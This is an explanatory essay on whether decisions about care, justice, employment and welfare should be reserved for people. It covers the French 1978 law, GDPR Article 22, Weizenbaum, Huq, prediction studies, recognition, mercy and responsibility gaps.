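# Which decisions should stay with people: care, justice, education, employment and democracy

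## What does it mean to reserve a decision for a person?

Courts, hospitals, schools, employers and governments decide who gets care, who wins a case, what mark an essay deserves and who loses a job. Until recently, people made nearly all of these decisions because nothing else could. AI systems can now make or draft many of them, and lawmakers in many countries have responded with rules that keep some decisions with people. Reserving a decision for a person means having such a rule, whether in law, an organisation's procedures or custom. The rule has to specify which part of the decision it protects, because most decisions consist of several pieces of work, and software can take over one while people keep the rest.

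### The stages of a decision

Suppose a flood has wrecked a woman's house and she asks a relief agency for a grant to rebuild it. The decision began before she applied, when the agency chose whether its money should go to the poorest families, to those in most danger, or to as many families as possible. To gather facts, the agency can send a caseworker to the house or have software read her form and a satellite image of the street. A person or a program then assesses how badly off she is compared with the family next door and recommends a result, such as half a grant and place 212 in the queue. An officer or a program decides, and the agency explains the result to her. If she thinks it is wrong, perhaps because the form had no box for her father's dialysis, she appeals and somebody hears her.

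Software can take over any of these stages without changing who handles the others. A caseworker might gather the facts, a model assess them, and an officer decide. Or a program might do everything up to and including the refusal, and a person hear the appeals. A model can even set the goal, if the agency lets it infer from past grants what the agency seems to care about.

*AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a model for allocating humanitarian aid, proposes one such division. The software ranks the applicants, does the planning and builds the queue. A person sets the weights used in the ranking, judges the cases, and can veto a result or ask for the reasons behind it. The overriding rule is that the system "may not reject anyone on its own," because a planning mistake wastes a trip, while a mistaken refusal deprives someone of aid. The rule would protect the woman from an automatic refusal. It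 would protect her much less if she were at place 212 in the queue and the money ran out at place 150, because she would then go without aid because of her ranking, even though no one had refused her. *AllotNet* does not treat human oversight as a guarantee.

In an *automated decision*, software determines the outcome and no person can in practice change it before it takes effect. *Decision support* is software that informs, drafts or recommends while a person decides. A *reserved decision* is one that a law, rule or custom allows only a person to make. A decision can be reserved under the rules and still be automated in practice, as when the law requires an officer's signature but the officer signs three hundred recommendations an hour without reading them.

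Calling the software's output advice does not by itself reserve the decision for a person. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) argued in *Minding the machine*, an analysis of the first EU rule on the subject, that a "plan" or a piece of "advice" can still count as a decision if whoever produces it is likely to act on it. Mixed arrangements also make decisions harder to challenge. As *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out, someone challenging a decision that a human made with a model's help needs to understand how the human used the recommendation, as well as how the model reached it.

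Reserving a decision for a person is narrower than opposing automation in general. The political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat, in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, defends a wider right that also covers people's work and their knowledge of where the things they consume come from. Bhorat's example is Pick n Pay, a South African retailer that scrapped a self-checkout pilot in 2016 after the country's largest union federation threatened a boycott. That dispute was about jobs and did not depend on the idea that only a person may total a grocery bill.

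### Three forms of the right

Lawyers often call the protection a "right to a human decision". *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, finds three main forms of this right in government proposals.

A right to contest applies after the machine has decided. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains one in Article 22(3). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as allowing a person affected by a fully automated decision, where the GDPR permits one, to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Under such a right, if the relief agency's software refuses the woman, she can object and a caseworker will look at her case again.

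Unlike an appeal, a right to opt out lets a person ask for a human decision-maker before the machine has decided anything. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights recommended this option. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms to distinguish the two, calling an appeal a form of "voice" and an opt-out a form of "exit".

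Exclusion keeps machines out of a kind of decision altogether, regardless of what the people concerned would prefer. The oldest example is the French rule of 1978 on court judgments, described below. A similar, more recent idea is the "human reserve" that Spanish lawyers discuss for certain public decisions.

The forms differ most in what they require of the person they protect. To contest a decision, the woman must notice that something went wrong and have the energy to fight it. To opt out, she must know in advance that software is going to decide. Exclusion requires nothing of her, but it prevents her from choosing the machine, even if she would prefer it because it is quicker or because she distrusts the local officials. A human review may not change the answer. Under the EU's 1995 rule, on Bygrave's reading, an organisation that received a valid objection had to critically re-examine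 the criteria behind its automated decision, but it could then keep them.

*The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed the right in some form. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, the lawyer Yuval Shany thinks the right is on its way to becoming a universal human right, but grants that laws still differ on which decisions it covers, how much human involvement it requires and whether it amounts to a ban, an opt-out or an appeal. Aziz Huq complained in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely.

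### Weizenbaum's argument

The best-known early case for keeping some tasks from computers came from Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT programmer who wrote the 1966 chatbot ELIZA. He was troubled by how readily its users thought it intelligent. In a passage from his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which David Berry reproduces in *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may even be correct, but he argues that "they ought not be given such tasks."

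In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered an attack on his book by McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and repeated that he set no upper limit on machine intelligence. But he held that a computer's intelligence must always remain alien over a certain range of human affairs, because a computer gets its knowledge of the world through a different kind of experience from a person's. Within that range, a machine may reach the right answer, but on grounds that "no human being should be willing to accept." Where the range begins and ends is therefore an ethical question, which no engineering result can settle. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, makes a related distinction between deciding, a computation that someone can program, and choosing, the product of judgment, which also takes in things like emotion.

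Weizenbaum's argument is most open to question where it moves from alien experience to unacceptable grounds. McCarthy (1976) challenged this step in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, pointing out that people who can neither see nor hear have very different experience from everyone else but still develop a surprisingly similar view of the world. The comparison has limits, since a deafblind child has a human body and usually a human family. Today's language models cast doubt on Weizenbaum's premise for a different reason. They have no childhood, but they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, so human affairs are not quite as alien to them as they were to a computer of 1976.

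### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

French legislators took up a similar worry in the same year. A newspaper had revealed SAFARI, a government plan to collect the state's data on every citizen under a single identifier, and the scandal led to a data protection bill. According to *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, by the legal scholar Christian Djeffal (2020), the government's draft of August 1976 banned completely automated decisions in courts and public administration, and parliament extended the ban to private bodies. The parliamentary report cited "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned that decisions would lose their "humane character". It admitted that human decision-makers are fallible, but also warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

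Under the final wording, in the French Senate's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), no court decision that involves an appraisal of human conduct may have as its basis (*pour fondement*) automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. For administrative and private decisions, such processing may not be the *sole* basis (*pour seul fondement*). An official could therefore rely partly on a computer profile, but a judge could not. Djeffal reads the clause on courts as outlawing even decision support. The ban was still narrow, covering only profiles and only appraisals of conduct. The next article gave everyone a right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing used against them, so the law of 1978 already combined exclusion with a right to contest.

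Few countries copied it until the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 obliged every member state to adopt a rule. Bygrave quotes the European Commission's two reasons. If institutions decide on the basis of a person's "data shadow" alone, that person loses the chance to influence the decision. And a computer's output has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so an official may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The Commission had first proposed a general ban. Parliament and the member states turned it into an individual right with exceptions, Article 15. A country could comply by giving people an opportunity to object to an automated decision, which went ahead if nobody did. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the article had almost no effect in practice.

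Article 22 of the GDPR, adopted in 2016, is its successor and the rule that most of the later debate refers to. It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, national or EU law, and consent, which the Commission had refused to accept as a ground in the 1990s. During the drafting, the European Parliament wanted to restrict decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated profiling. Negotiators dropped "or predominantly", and courts and regulators have had to work out how much human involvement takes a decision outside "solely".

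Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 22 is a right that someone must invoke or a prohibition that applies by itself. Djeffal thinks this matters a great deal, because a company that faces trouble only when an individual complains may gamble that nobody will. The right to contest in Article 22(3) is not much clearer, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) repeats an earlier verdict that the regulation leaves it "barely articulated". Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right at the explaining stage. When certain high-risk systems help to make a decision about someone, that person can ask what role the system played, even if it did not decide alone.

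The GDPR is under revision. In its press release *Digital rulebook* (21 October 2026), the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on simplifying the data protection rules. Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the EU institutions come next.

### Performance objections and principled objections

For most of this history, these machines barely existed. McCarthy himself thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature. In 1992 the Commission wrote about a danger that might become serious in future, and in 2000 Bygrave still found that fully automated decisions of the relevant kind were far from widespread. Anyone who wanted a human judge could say that a computer couldn't do the job well enough. By the end of 2026, that objection no longer holds for a large share of cases. AI systems can read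 a file, question an applicant, apply the rules, draft a reasoned decision and answer the complaint that follows, and they do much of this well. In *Automation Rights* (2024), the law professor Orly Lobel cites significant evidence that automation is effective in health care, finance, public administration and other high-stakes fields, and she is puzzled that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest.

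Whether it is puzzling to insist that a person decide depends on the reason for insisting. A *performance objection* to automation, such as that screening software discriminates, makes mistakes or cannot give its reasons, no longer applies once the software is good enough. A *principled objection* applies however well the machine performs. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether anything would still be wrong with letting a system decide if it erred less often than the best official, treated like cases alike and explained itself clearly.

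Weizenbaum made both kinds of objection, sometimes in the same paragraph. He wrote that "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", and the word "now" allows for the possibility of a wiser machine later. But he also claimed that a computer's grounds for a decision are *always* unacceptable, an objection that would apply even to a wiser machine.

Weizenbaum's quarrel with McCarthy over psychotherapy shows how hard the line can be to defend. McCarthy asked whether a program that gave psychiatric treatment would be immoral even if its makers tested it for efficacy and side effects as doctors test any treatment. Weizenbaum said he would oppose it even if it "cured" people. He wrote that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that the question is what else it does to the patient. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. McCarthy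 replied that lobotomy does not cure anyone if it destroys essential parts of the personality, which made avoiding that harm part of the definition of a cure. Critics of automation often meet this kind of reply. A defender can add whatever they say is missing to the list of things a good machine must deliver, turning an objection of principle into one about performance. The reply works when the missing thing is an effect on the patient, which someone could in principle measure, but it works less well when the objection concerns who made the decision, because improving a program does not make it a person.

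Some of the reasons that Shany collects from laws and their drafting records concern performance, and others concern principle. Discrimination and arbitrariness are mostly matters of performance. Lack of accountability looks more like a matter of principle, if only a person can take the blame. Dignity can also be a matter of principle. Bygrave thought that being judged by a machine might, in some circumstances, be in itself an insult serious enough to matter legally. Excluding the affected person from the decision is harder to classify, because a system that revised its decision in response to what the flood victim said would meet part of the complaint.

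The two kinds of objection call for different rules. A performance objection supports reserving the decision only until the machine passes a test. Someone with a principled objection has to accept that keeping a person in charge may mean more mistakes, and say how many they would tolerate. Their objection may also apply to only some stages of the decision. For example, they can think that no machine should refuse the woman her grant and still be glad that one read the satellite image.

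## If a machine decides better, why insist on a person?

Anyone who wants to reserve a decision for a person has to say what the person adds. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concluded in 2020 that no good general answer exists for decisions that governments make about large numbers of individuals, such as who gets bail or welfare. He rejected the four best justifications he could find for a right to a human decision.

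### Huq's four justifications

Accuracy is the most obvious reason to insist on a person. A defendant may feel sure that a human judge would have correctly decided a case the program got wrong, but the law has never guaranteed anyone a correct decision. American courts require only that a procedure keep errors across all cases to an acceptable level, and criminal trials, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty, will convict some innocent people. The relevant comparison is therefore between error rates, and Huq thinks machines usually have lower ones on tasks that both can do. In a study he cites of domestic violence cases, a machine-led procedure would have cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. He also doesn't think human judges cure bias, since they can spread their mistakes just as unevenly and make more of them.

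Another justification for human decisions rests on the interests of the person whose case is being decided. She may value taking part for its own sake, because being heard is a matter of dignity. Huq doubts that human officials do much for her dignity. A welfare claimant may get a few minutes with a powerful stranger who ranks her, airs her failings and perhaps takes a dislike to her, and a screen could be less humiliating. He mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that people found easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged." The remaining reason is a simple wish to deal with a human being, which he suspects the next generation may not share. He adds that even if she is hoping for mercy, no one has a right to it.

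The applicant may also know something that would change the result. Huq's test case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one caught the mistake until a conscientious employee looked into it. The case is hard for Huq, but he has several replies. Reviewers introduce errors as well as removing them. Some people who appeal will be what he calls Elizabeth Taylors, who deserved their refusal but have the money or education to contest it, and a reviewer can't easily tell them from the Catherine Taylors. When an Elizabeth wins, a needier claimant may go without. Often nothing the applicant could say would matter, because the law has fixed which facts count. And if the system's data are bad, Huq wants the government to correct them for everyone, since rescuing applicants one at a time can delay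 the correction.

Huq's main example of discretion doing harm is federal sentencing. Until 2005, American judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them advisory, the differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. This is weaker evidence than he needs, because it shows only that judges became less consistent. A rule can be consistently too harsh, and Huq concedes in a footnote that disparities alone do not prove an arrangement flawed.

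The reply about closed lists is also too quick. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes a system that assessed how much home care sick people should get from the state. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. The law's list of relevant facts may have been adequate here, but the form recorded a severe disability as the absence of a problem. Huq would rightly say that the agency should fix the form, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and the amputee needs care in the meantime.

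Huq's third group of justifications concerns how the machine reaches its result. Critics complain that it gives no reasons and judges people by statistics about groups instead of as individuals. On reasons, Huq answers that governments often act without giving any, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a system's designers have already put their reasons into its choice of data and goals. The textbook chapter rejects this sort of comparison. Such software mostly replaces bureaucracies rather than lone individuals, and societies made bureaucracies give reasons and hear challenges precisely because the people in them are inscrutable and prone to error. The opacity of human decisions is therefore an argument for demanding reasons from both people and machines.

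Huq accepts part of the critics' argument about individual attention. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue right now, while a friend in front of it can see that it is. If the screen is actually red, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend's mistake needs an explanation, such as poor eyesight, because her evidence depends on what the screen actually shows. Huq sees nothing wrong with using the owner's kind of evidence for predictions, as governments already do when they require seat belts. Blaming someone for a past act is different, because if courts convicted people on the grounds that people like them usually did it, nobody in that group would gain anything by behaving well. But most of the government systems he was writing about make predictions, and a machine can also use individual evidence,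 so he finds no general right to a human decision.

The last justification concerns the effects on people other than the one being decided about. Machine decisions take few resources, so governments may make too many of them. Huq's example is lethal drone strikes. Automation can also concentrate power in organisations that own the data, and it can freeze legal rules that judges would otherwise have adapted. Huq takes these dangers seriously but thinks an individual right is a poor tool against them, because it depends on scattered and often vulnerable people choosing to use it. He considers audits or breaking up concentrations of power more direct. His objection seems sound for a right to contest a decision or opt out, but it has less force against excluding machines from a decision, because that doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

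### A right to a better decision

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. Statisticians call a model calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the people it rates at a 10% risk go on to do the thing predicted. Huq uses the term more broadly. The system must not rest on flawed training data, and it must meet the industry's usual performance standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. People could enforce this right in court.

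In *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, reads the proposal as a right to whichever decision is better, human or machine. He points out that many people already prefer to leave humans out. eBay customers who have used the company's automated dispute tool are more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute. Claimants who wait years for a hearing in a government program might also prefer an automated process. He expects people may eventually demand a right to a *machine* decision.

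Both men make exceptions. Coglianese excludes fundamental value choices. Huq rules out machines for questions that have an ethical component, ask about causes, lack enough historical data or offer nothing definite to predict. He presents these as technical limits, and he was writing about programs that learn to sort cases from thousands of past examples. Today's language models can discuss a moral dilemma or an unprecedented case without such a training set, though whether anyone should let them settle one is a separate question. Because Huq's exceptions concern how well machines perform, they apply to fewer cases as the technology improves.

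In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), the Oxford employment lawyer Jeremias Adams-Prassl goes through the purposes people have given for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". Huq objected that the right lacks a justification, whereas Adams-Prassl shares many of the aims behind it but thinks that putting a human in the loop doesn't achieve them. In an interview for Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, he said that the human in the loop often fails to protect anyone from bias or error, and that the UK would have no general right to a human decision as of January 2026. He wants the law to involve people "before, after, and above the loop", where they would frame automated systems and contest what those systems do.

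### Do machines decide better?

This question rests largely on the premise that machines make fewer mistakes. Psychologists have tested that premise since 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines two methods that use the same kinds of information, such as test results, life history and interviewers' ratings. In the clinical method, a person thinks the information over informally, perhaps with colleagues, while in the mechanical method, an explicit procedure such as an equation produces the answer. Across 136 studies, the mechanical method was almost always as good or better.

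*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinician in only 6% to 16%, while the rest showed no substantial difference. Experience didn't help the clinicians, and they did worse relative to the mechanical methods when they had interview material. The mechanical methods were mostly simple formulas, from decades before modern AI. But the studies compared ways of *combining* information, and someone still had to decide what information to collect and record it properly, which the amputee's assessor did not do.

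Bail let researchers compare machines with judges, whose decisions had real consequences. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on New York City cases to predict which defendants would commit misconduct if released, mainly by missing a court date. In their simulations, releasing people according to the model could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing misconduct.

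The judges' mistakes followed a pattern, summarised in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges. They tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from all levels of risk, rather than just the next most risky. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction errors. He also found that replacing judges' decisions only where they made such errors was a clear improvement, while the result of replacing all their decisions depended on what one wanted from the bail system.

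In a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge made better decisions than a different algorithm would have made alone (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). The trial randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a points score based on age and criminal history that comes with a recommendation for or against cash bail. In the 943 cases decided without the score, the judge set cash bail 25% of the time, while following the score's recommendation would have meant setting it 36% of the time. Much of that extra severity was unnecessary, because relying on the score alone would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it. Seeing the score did not measurably improve the judge's decisions either. The tool is much cruder than the New York model, but according to Dyevre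 and Shahvaroughi most risk tools in use are of this older kind, so the New York results are not a good reason for a court to buy one.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting lesions in colonoscopies, recognising deepfakes, checking news headlines and predicting rearrests. The AI was right 77% of the time. It disagreed with the human in about a third of cases. In 21% of all cases only the AI was right, and in 13% only the human was, which is a clear lead for the AI but far from an overwhelming one. Of the arrangements compared with ordinary AI advice, the best had the human and the AI judge separately, with a second person deciding when they disagreed. In all ten datasets this did better than showing the human the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.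 The experiments date from 2019 onwards, so most of the AI systems in them are far behind those of late 2026, and the AI's lead today is probably larger. All the tasks, however, had an answer that somebody could check.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Many important decisions prevent anyone from finding out how the alternative would have turned out. Suppose a firm hires 200 of 1,000 applicants. After a year it knows how those 200 have done, but not how the other 800 would have done. A model trained on the firm's records would have hired one of the 800, a man whose file looks just like those of the firm's best employees. To check whether the model was right, an analyst might assume he would have done as well as the average employee with a similar file, and so count him as a good worker whom the hiring manager missed.

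But the manager may have turned him down because he screamed at the receptionist, and the file doesn't mention it. In that case, the analyst has credited the model for picking someone who would have been a disastrous hire. Or the manager may have disliked his accent, and the model was right. Nobody can tell from the records which happened. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects bail and university admissions.

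The New York researchers could partly get around this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. On average the two see similar people. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, let the model choose ten more to jail, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80, because they know how all of these people behaved after release. They can't know how the ten people the lenient judge jailed would have behaved, so they had to try different assumptions. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues never tested the score on its own, so they could calculate only a range for how much better or worse it would have done.

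Missing outcomes hide people's mistakes at least as well as they hide machines' mistakes, so they don't favour human decision-makers. A judge who jails a harmless man never learns that he was harmless, and an employer can reject excellent applicants for decades without finding out.

### Better at what?

Even when every outcome is recorded, someone has to choose which outcome matters. Courts want to know who will commit crimes, but they can only count who is arrested again, which depends partly on where the police are. In a hypothetical case, a court has 1,000 defendants from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south, and 200 in each group would commit an offence if released. Police patrol the north heavily and would arrest 150 of the 200 offenders there, but only 50 of the 200 in the south.

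A model trained on rearrests gives every northerner a 15% risk and every southerner a 5% risk. Both figures are exactly right. The court can jail 1,000 people, so it follows the model and jails the entire north. A human judge with the same limit jails 500 people from each region and catches 120 offenders in each, because the judge is slightly better than chance at spotting them.

| Who chooses the 1,000 to jail | Rearrests prevented | Offences prevented |
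|---|---|---|
| The model | 150 | 200 |
| The judge | 120 | 240 |

Assume for simplicity that each offender commits one offence. The judge prevents more crime than the model and doesn't jail defendants just because they live in the heavily patrolled half of the city. Yet if the two are compared by rearrests, the model beats the judge by a quarter. More testing would not expose the problem, because the model predicts rearrest perfectly. Once the court follows the model, it releases nobody from the north, so the court stops collecting the evidence that might have led it to reconsider.

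Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing outcomes to predict that depend less on policing, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies that predict missed court dates more. A related mistake is to treat a judge's decision as a prediction. A judge who gives a low-risk offender a long sentence may be punishing a terrible crime. If so, a model's better predictions of reoffending don't show that the judge was mistaken.

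People can also agree on the target but disagree about which errors are worse. In Dane County, if the aim is to stop people missing court, the judge is clearly preferable to the score when an unnecessary demand for cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongly lenient release. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, the threshold is only 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data don't show which is better. Computation can't determine the right ratio, because the ratio expresses how much unnecessary hardship a community will accept to avoid a given harm.

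Somebody therefore has to choose the target and the ratio, however well the machine can hit the target and apply the ratio. But this does not justify a right to a human decision in each case, because a legislature could make the choice once and let software apply it in every case. That would be closer to Adams-Prassl's involvement "before the loop" than to anything in Article 22.

The case against a right to a human decision is strongest against objections about performance, which weaken as models improve. Huq is less convincing on objections of principle. He sets aside "dignity" and "autonomy" as too vague to use without a fuller theory behind them. He also considers the claim that a state earns its citizens' allegiance partly by letting them take part in decisions about them. He does not find it compelling, but admits that he may not have a complete answer to it. That claim is about recognition,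 so a lower error rate does not answer it or determine who should be accountable for the errors that remain.

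## What do presence, empathy, responsibility and recognition add?

Huq dismissed dignity as too vague to support a right to a human decision. Other lawyers and philosophers have tried to make it more definite by naming what a person contributes that even a better machine would lack. Their proposals include recognition, being subject to the same law, having someone to blame, empathy, attention and the survival of human judgment.

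The case of the flood victim in the relief agency's queue can help test these arguments. Suppose she appeals against a half grant, and half is the right answer. In one version, an indifferent official with full authority to change the result skims her file for a minute without looking up and confirms it. In the other, an AI system asks about her father's dialysis, works out what the treatment costs the household, explains why the grant is still half, and offers to look again if she sends the clinic's bills. If an argument for human deciders also counts against the official, then a human decider isn't enough to satisfy it. If the AI system satisfies the argument, then it was an objection to how well machines perform, not to machines deciding.

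### Dignity, secular and religious

The philosopher John Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, makes a secular case by comparing cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient mostly wants the right diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a program produced it. But a robot judge's sentence, even if it were less biased and more consistent than a human judge's, would sacrifice "the ideal of reciprocity among fellow citizens." Tasioulas adds that machines have no share in human solidarity and that people cannot hold them to account as they can a judge.

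He presents the contrast as an intuition, so anyone who doesn't share it will want to know what reciprocity consists of. Many decisions also fall between his two examples. The relief agency measures the woman's need, which is like a diagnosis, but it also ranks her claim against her neighbours', which is more like judging.

The religious form of the argument has a stronger premise. In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God created them in his image, so their dignity doesn't depend on what they can do and would remain intact even if a machine outperformed every official. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence." Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, on the condition of industrial workers.

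This premise alone doesn't show that a person must decide. It requires the agency to treat the woman as someone of immeasurable worth, and an accurate machine might serve that aim better than a careless official. The argument also needs the premise that judging a person is an act of conscience, for which the judge answers to God. A believer can accept that, but a legislature whose citizens have many faiths or none needs a reason they can share. The religious argument does have an advantage over its secular rivals, because it would still hold if engineers built a machine with feelings. It bases human dignity on God and not on any capacity that engineers could reproduce.

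### Recognition

Recognition means that another person treats you as someone whose claims and point of view count. The German philosopher Axel Honneth distinguishes three kinds of recognition, which are love, rights and esteem. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, love affirms a person's needs and builds basic self-confidence, while rights acknowledge their capacity to act as a moral agent. Esteem is appreciation of what they contribute to society. Most theories of recognition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, assume that people need recognition from others to form a practical identity, and that without it they find it much harder to see themselves and their projects as valuable.

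Applied to decisions, the argument is that an institution with power over the woman owes her recognition, which only someone capable of seeing her as an equal can give. On this view, a machine can't give it, so even a correct decision by a machine withholds something she is owed. The premise about equals goes back to Hegel, who observed that a master gets little satisfaction from a slave's acknowledgement because he doesn't think the slave's opinion counts. Acknowledgement from a machine has a similar problem.

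Rosalie Waelen applies the theory to AI in *The Struggle for Recognition in the Age of Facial Recognition Technology*. She argues that facial analysis software can misrecognise people, which is worse than misidentifying them. They may be treated as less important than others, and the software may classify them in ways that clash with their sense of who they are. Engineers could fix much of this clash, for instance by letting people describe themselves instead of having the software infer who they are. The unequal treatment is harder to fix this way.

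But people can gain recognition through rules as well as through personal contact. When a state pays every citizen over 67 the same pension, no official needs to meet them, and few pensioners feel slighted. An in-person means test can be far more degrading. Philosophers' standard examples of misrecognition, such as the racism and colonialism that Frantz Fanon wrote about, also involve people mistreating other people.

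Honneth's followers can accept the pension example, since on his account equal rights are a form of recognition. But they can reply that it covers only decisions the law settles from a fact such as a birth date. If someone has to judge whether the woman is honest, or whether her need is greater than her neighbour's, applying the same rule to everyone doesn't settle the matter, and she may want an equal to hear her side.

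The indifferent official gives her no recognition. The theory at least explains what he did wrong, because he could have looked up and didn't. She can resent him for that, whereas with the machine she can sensibly resent only the people who installed it. But a justified grievance is not much of a benefit, so recognition gives her little reason to prefer the official to the machine. A right to a human decision gives her only a chance of recognition, and the value of that chance depends on how officials behave.

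### Role reversal and mercy

The case for a human official is stronger when it rests on who may sit in judgment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue on democratic grounds that the people who judge should be people whom others could judge in turn. A juror who convicts a driver today could be tried under the same law next year, and knowing this reminds her that "there but for the grace of god" she might be the defendant. Judgment then becomes a form of self-rule. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that a machine should not convict anyone, however accurate it is, until machines can stand trial themselves. Their argument opposes an ideal of automation and standardisation that, according to a review in Jotwell, many legal scholars now hold.

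Their main example is the criminal jury, and the idea fits some other decisions better than others. The aid officer's own house could flood, and a manager who dismisses people could be dismissed herself. But a teacher who marks a twelve-year-old's essay will not be a pupil of that age again. A well-paid judge is unlikely to apply for emergency housing, although he would be subject to the same rules if he did.

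Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. For example, role reversal may discourage judges from stretching the criminal law, since they could later face the stretched version themselves. An AI judge with no enemies or career might not need that deterrent. Even if human judges need to be subject to their own rulings, it doesn't follow that AI judges do.

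Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) strengthen their case in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* by tying role reversal to mercy. Drawing on a tradition that includes Aristotle and Seneca, they argue that being able to trade places with the people they judge makes judges merciful, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate." *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, UConn School of Law's summary of a talk, makes the more cautious claim that mercy will be much harder to automate than justice, because justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it.

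A merciful judge spares a particular offender, perhaps because she sees something of herself in him, whereas software programmed to take a year off every fiftieth sentence would be running a lottery. Mercy is also unfair for this reason, since judges see themselves in some defendants more easily than in others. A legal system that could never show mercy might still be worse than one that sometimes does, even though, as Huq points out, nobody has a right to it. However, if the case for human decision-makers rests on mercy, it doesn't cover the indifferent official, who could trade places with the woman as easily as anyone but has no mercy to offer her.

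### Answerability and the responsibility gap

If the decision turns out to be wrong, the woman may want someone who can give reasons, take the blame and put things right. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias explained why there might be no such person. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The makers and operators of a machine that learns from experience can't fully do either, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*, where no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

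Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. If such a weapon commits a war crime, its programmers didn't intend the crime, its commander couldn't foresee it, and nobody can punish the weapon because it can't suffer. John Danaher added in 2016 that people who have been wronged look for someone to punish, and may settle on a scapegoat if nobody deserves punishment.

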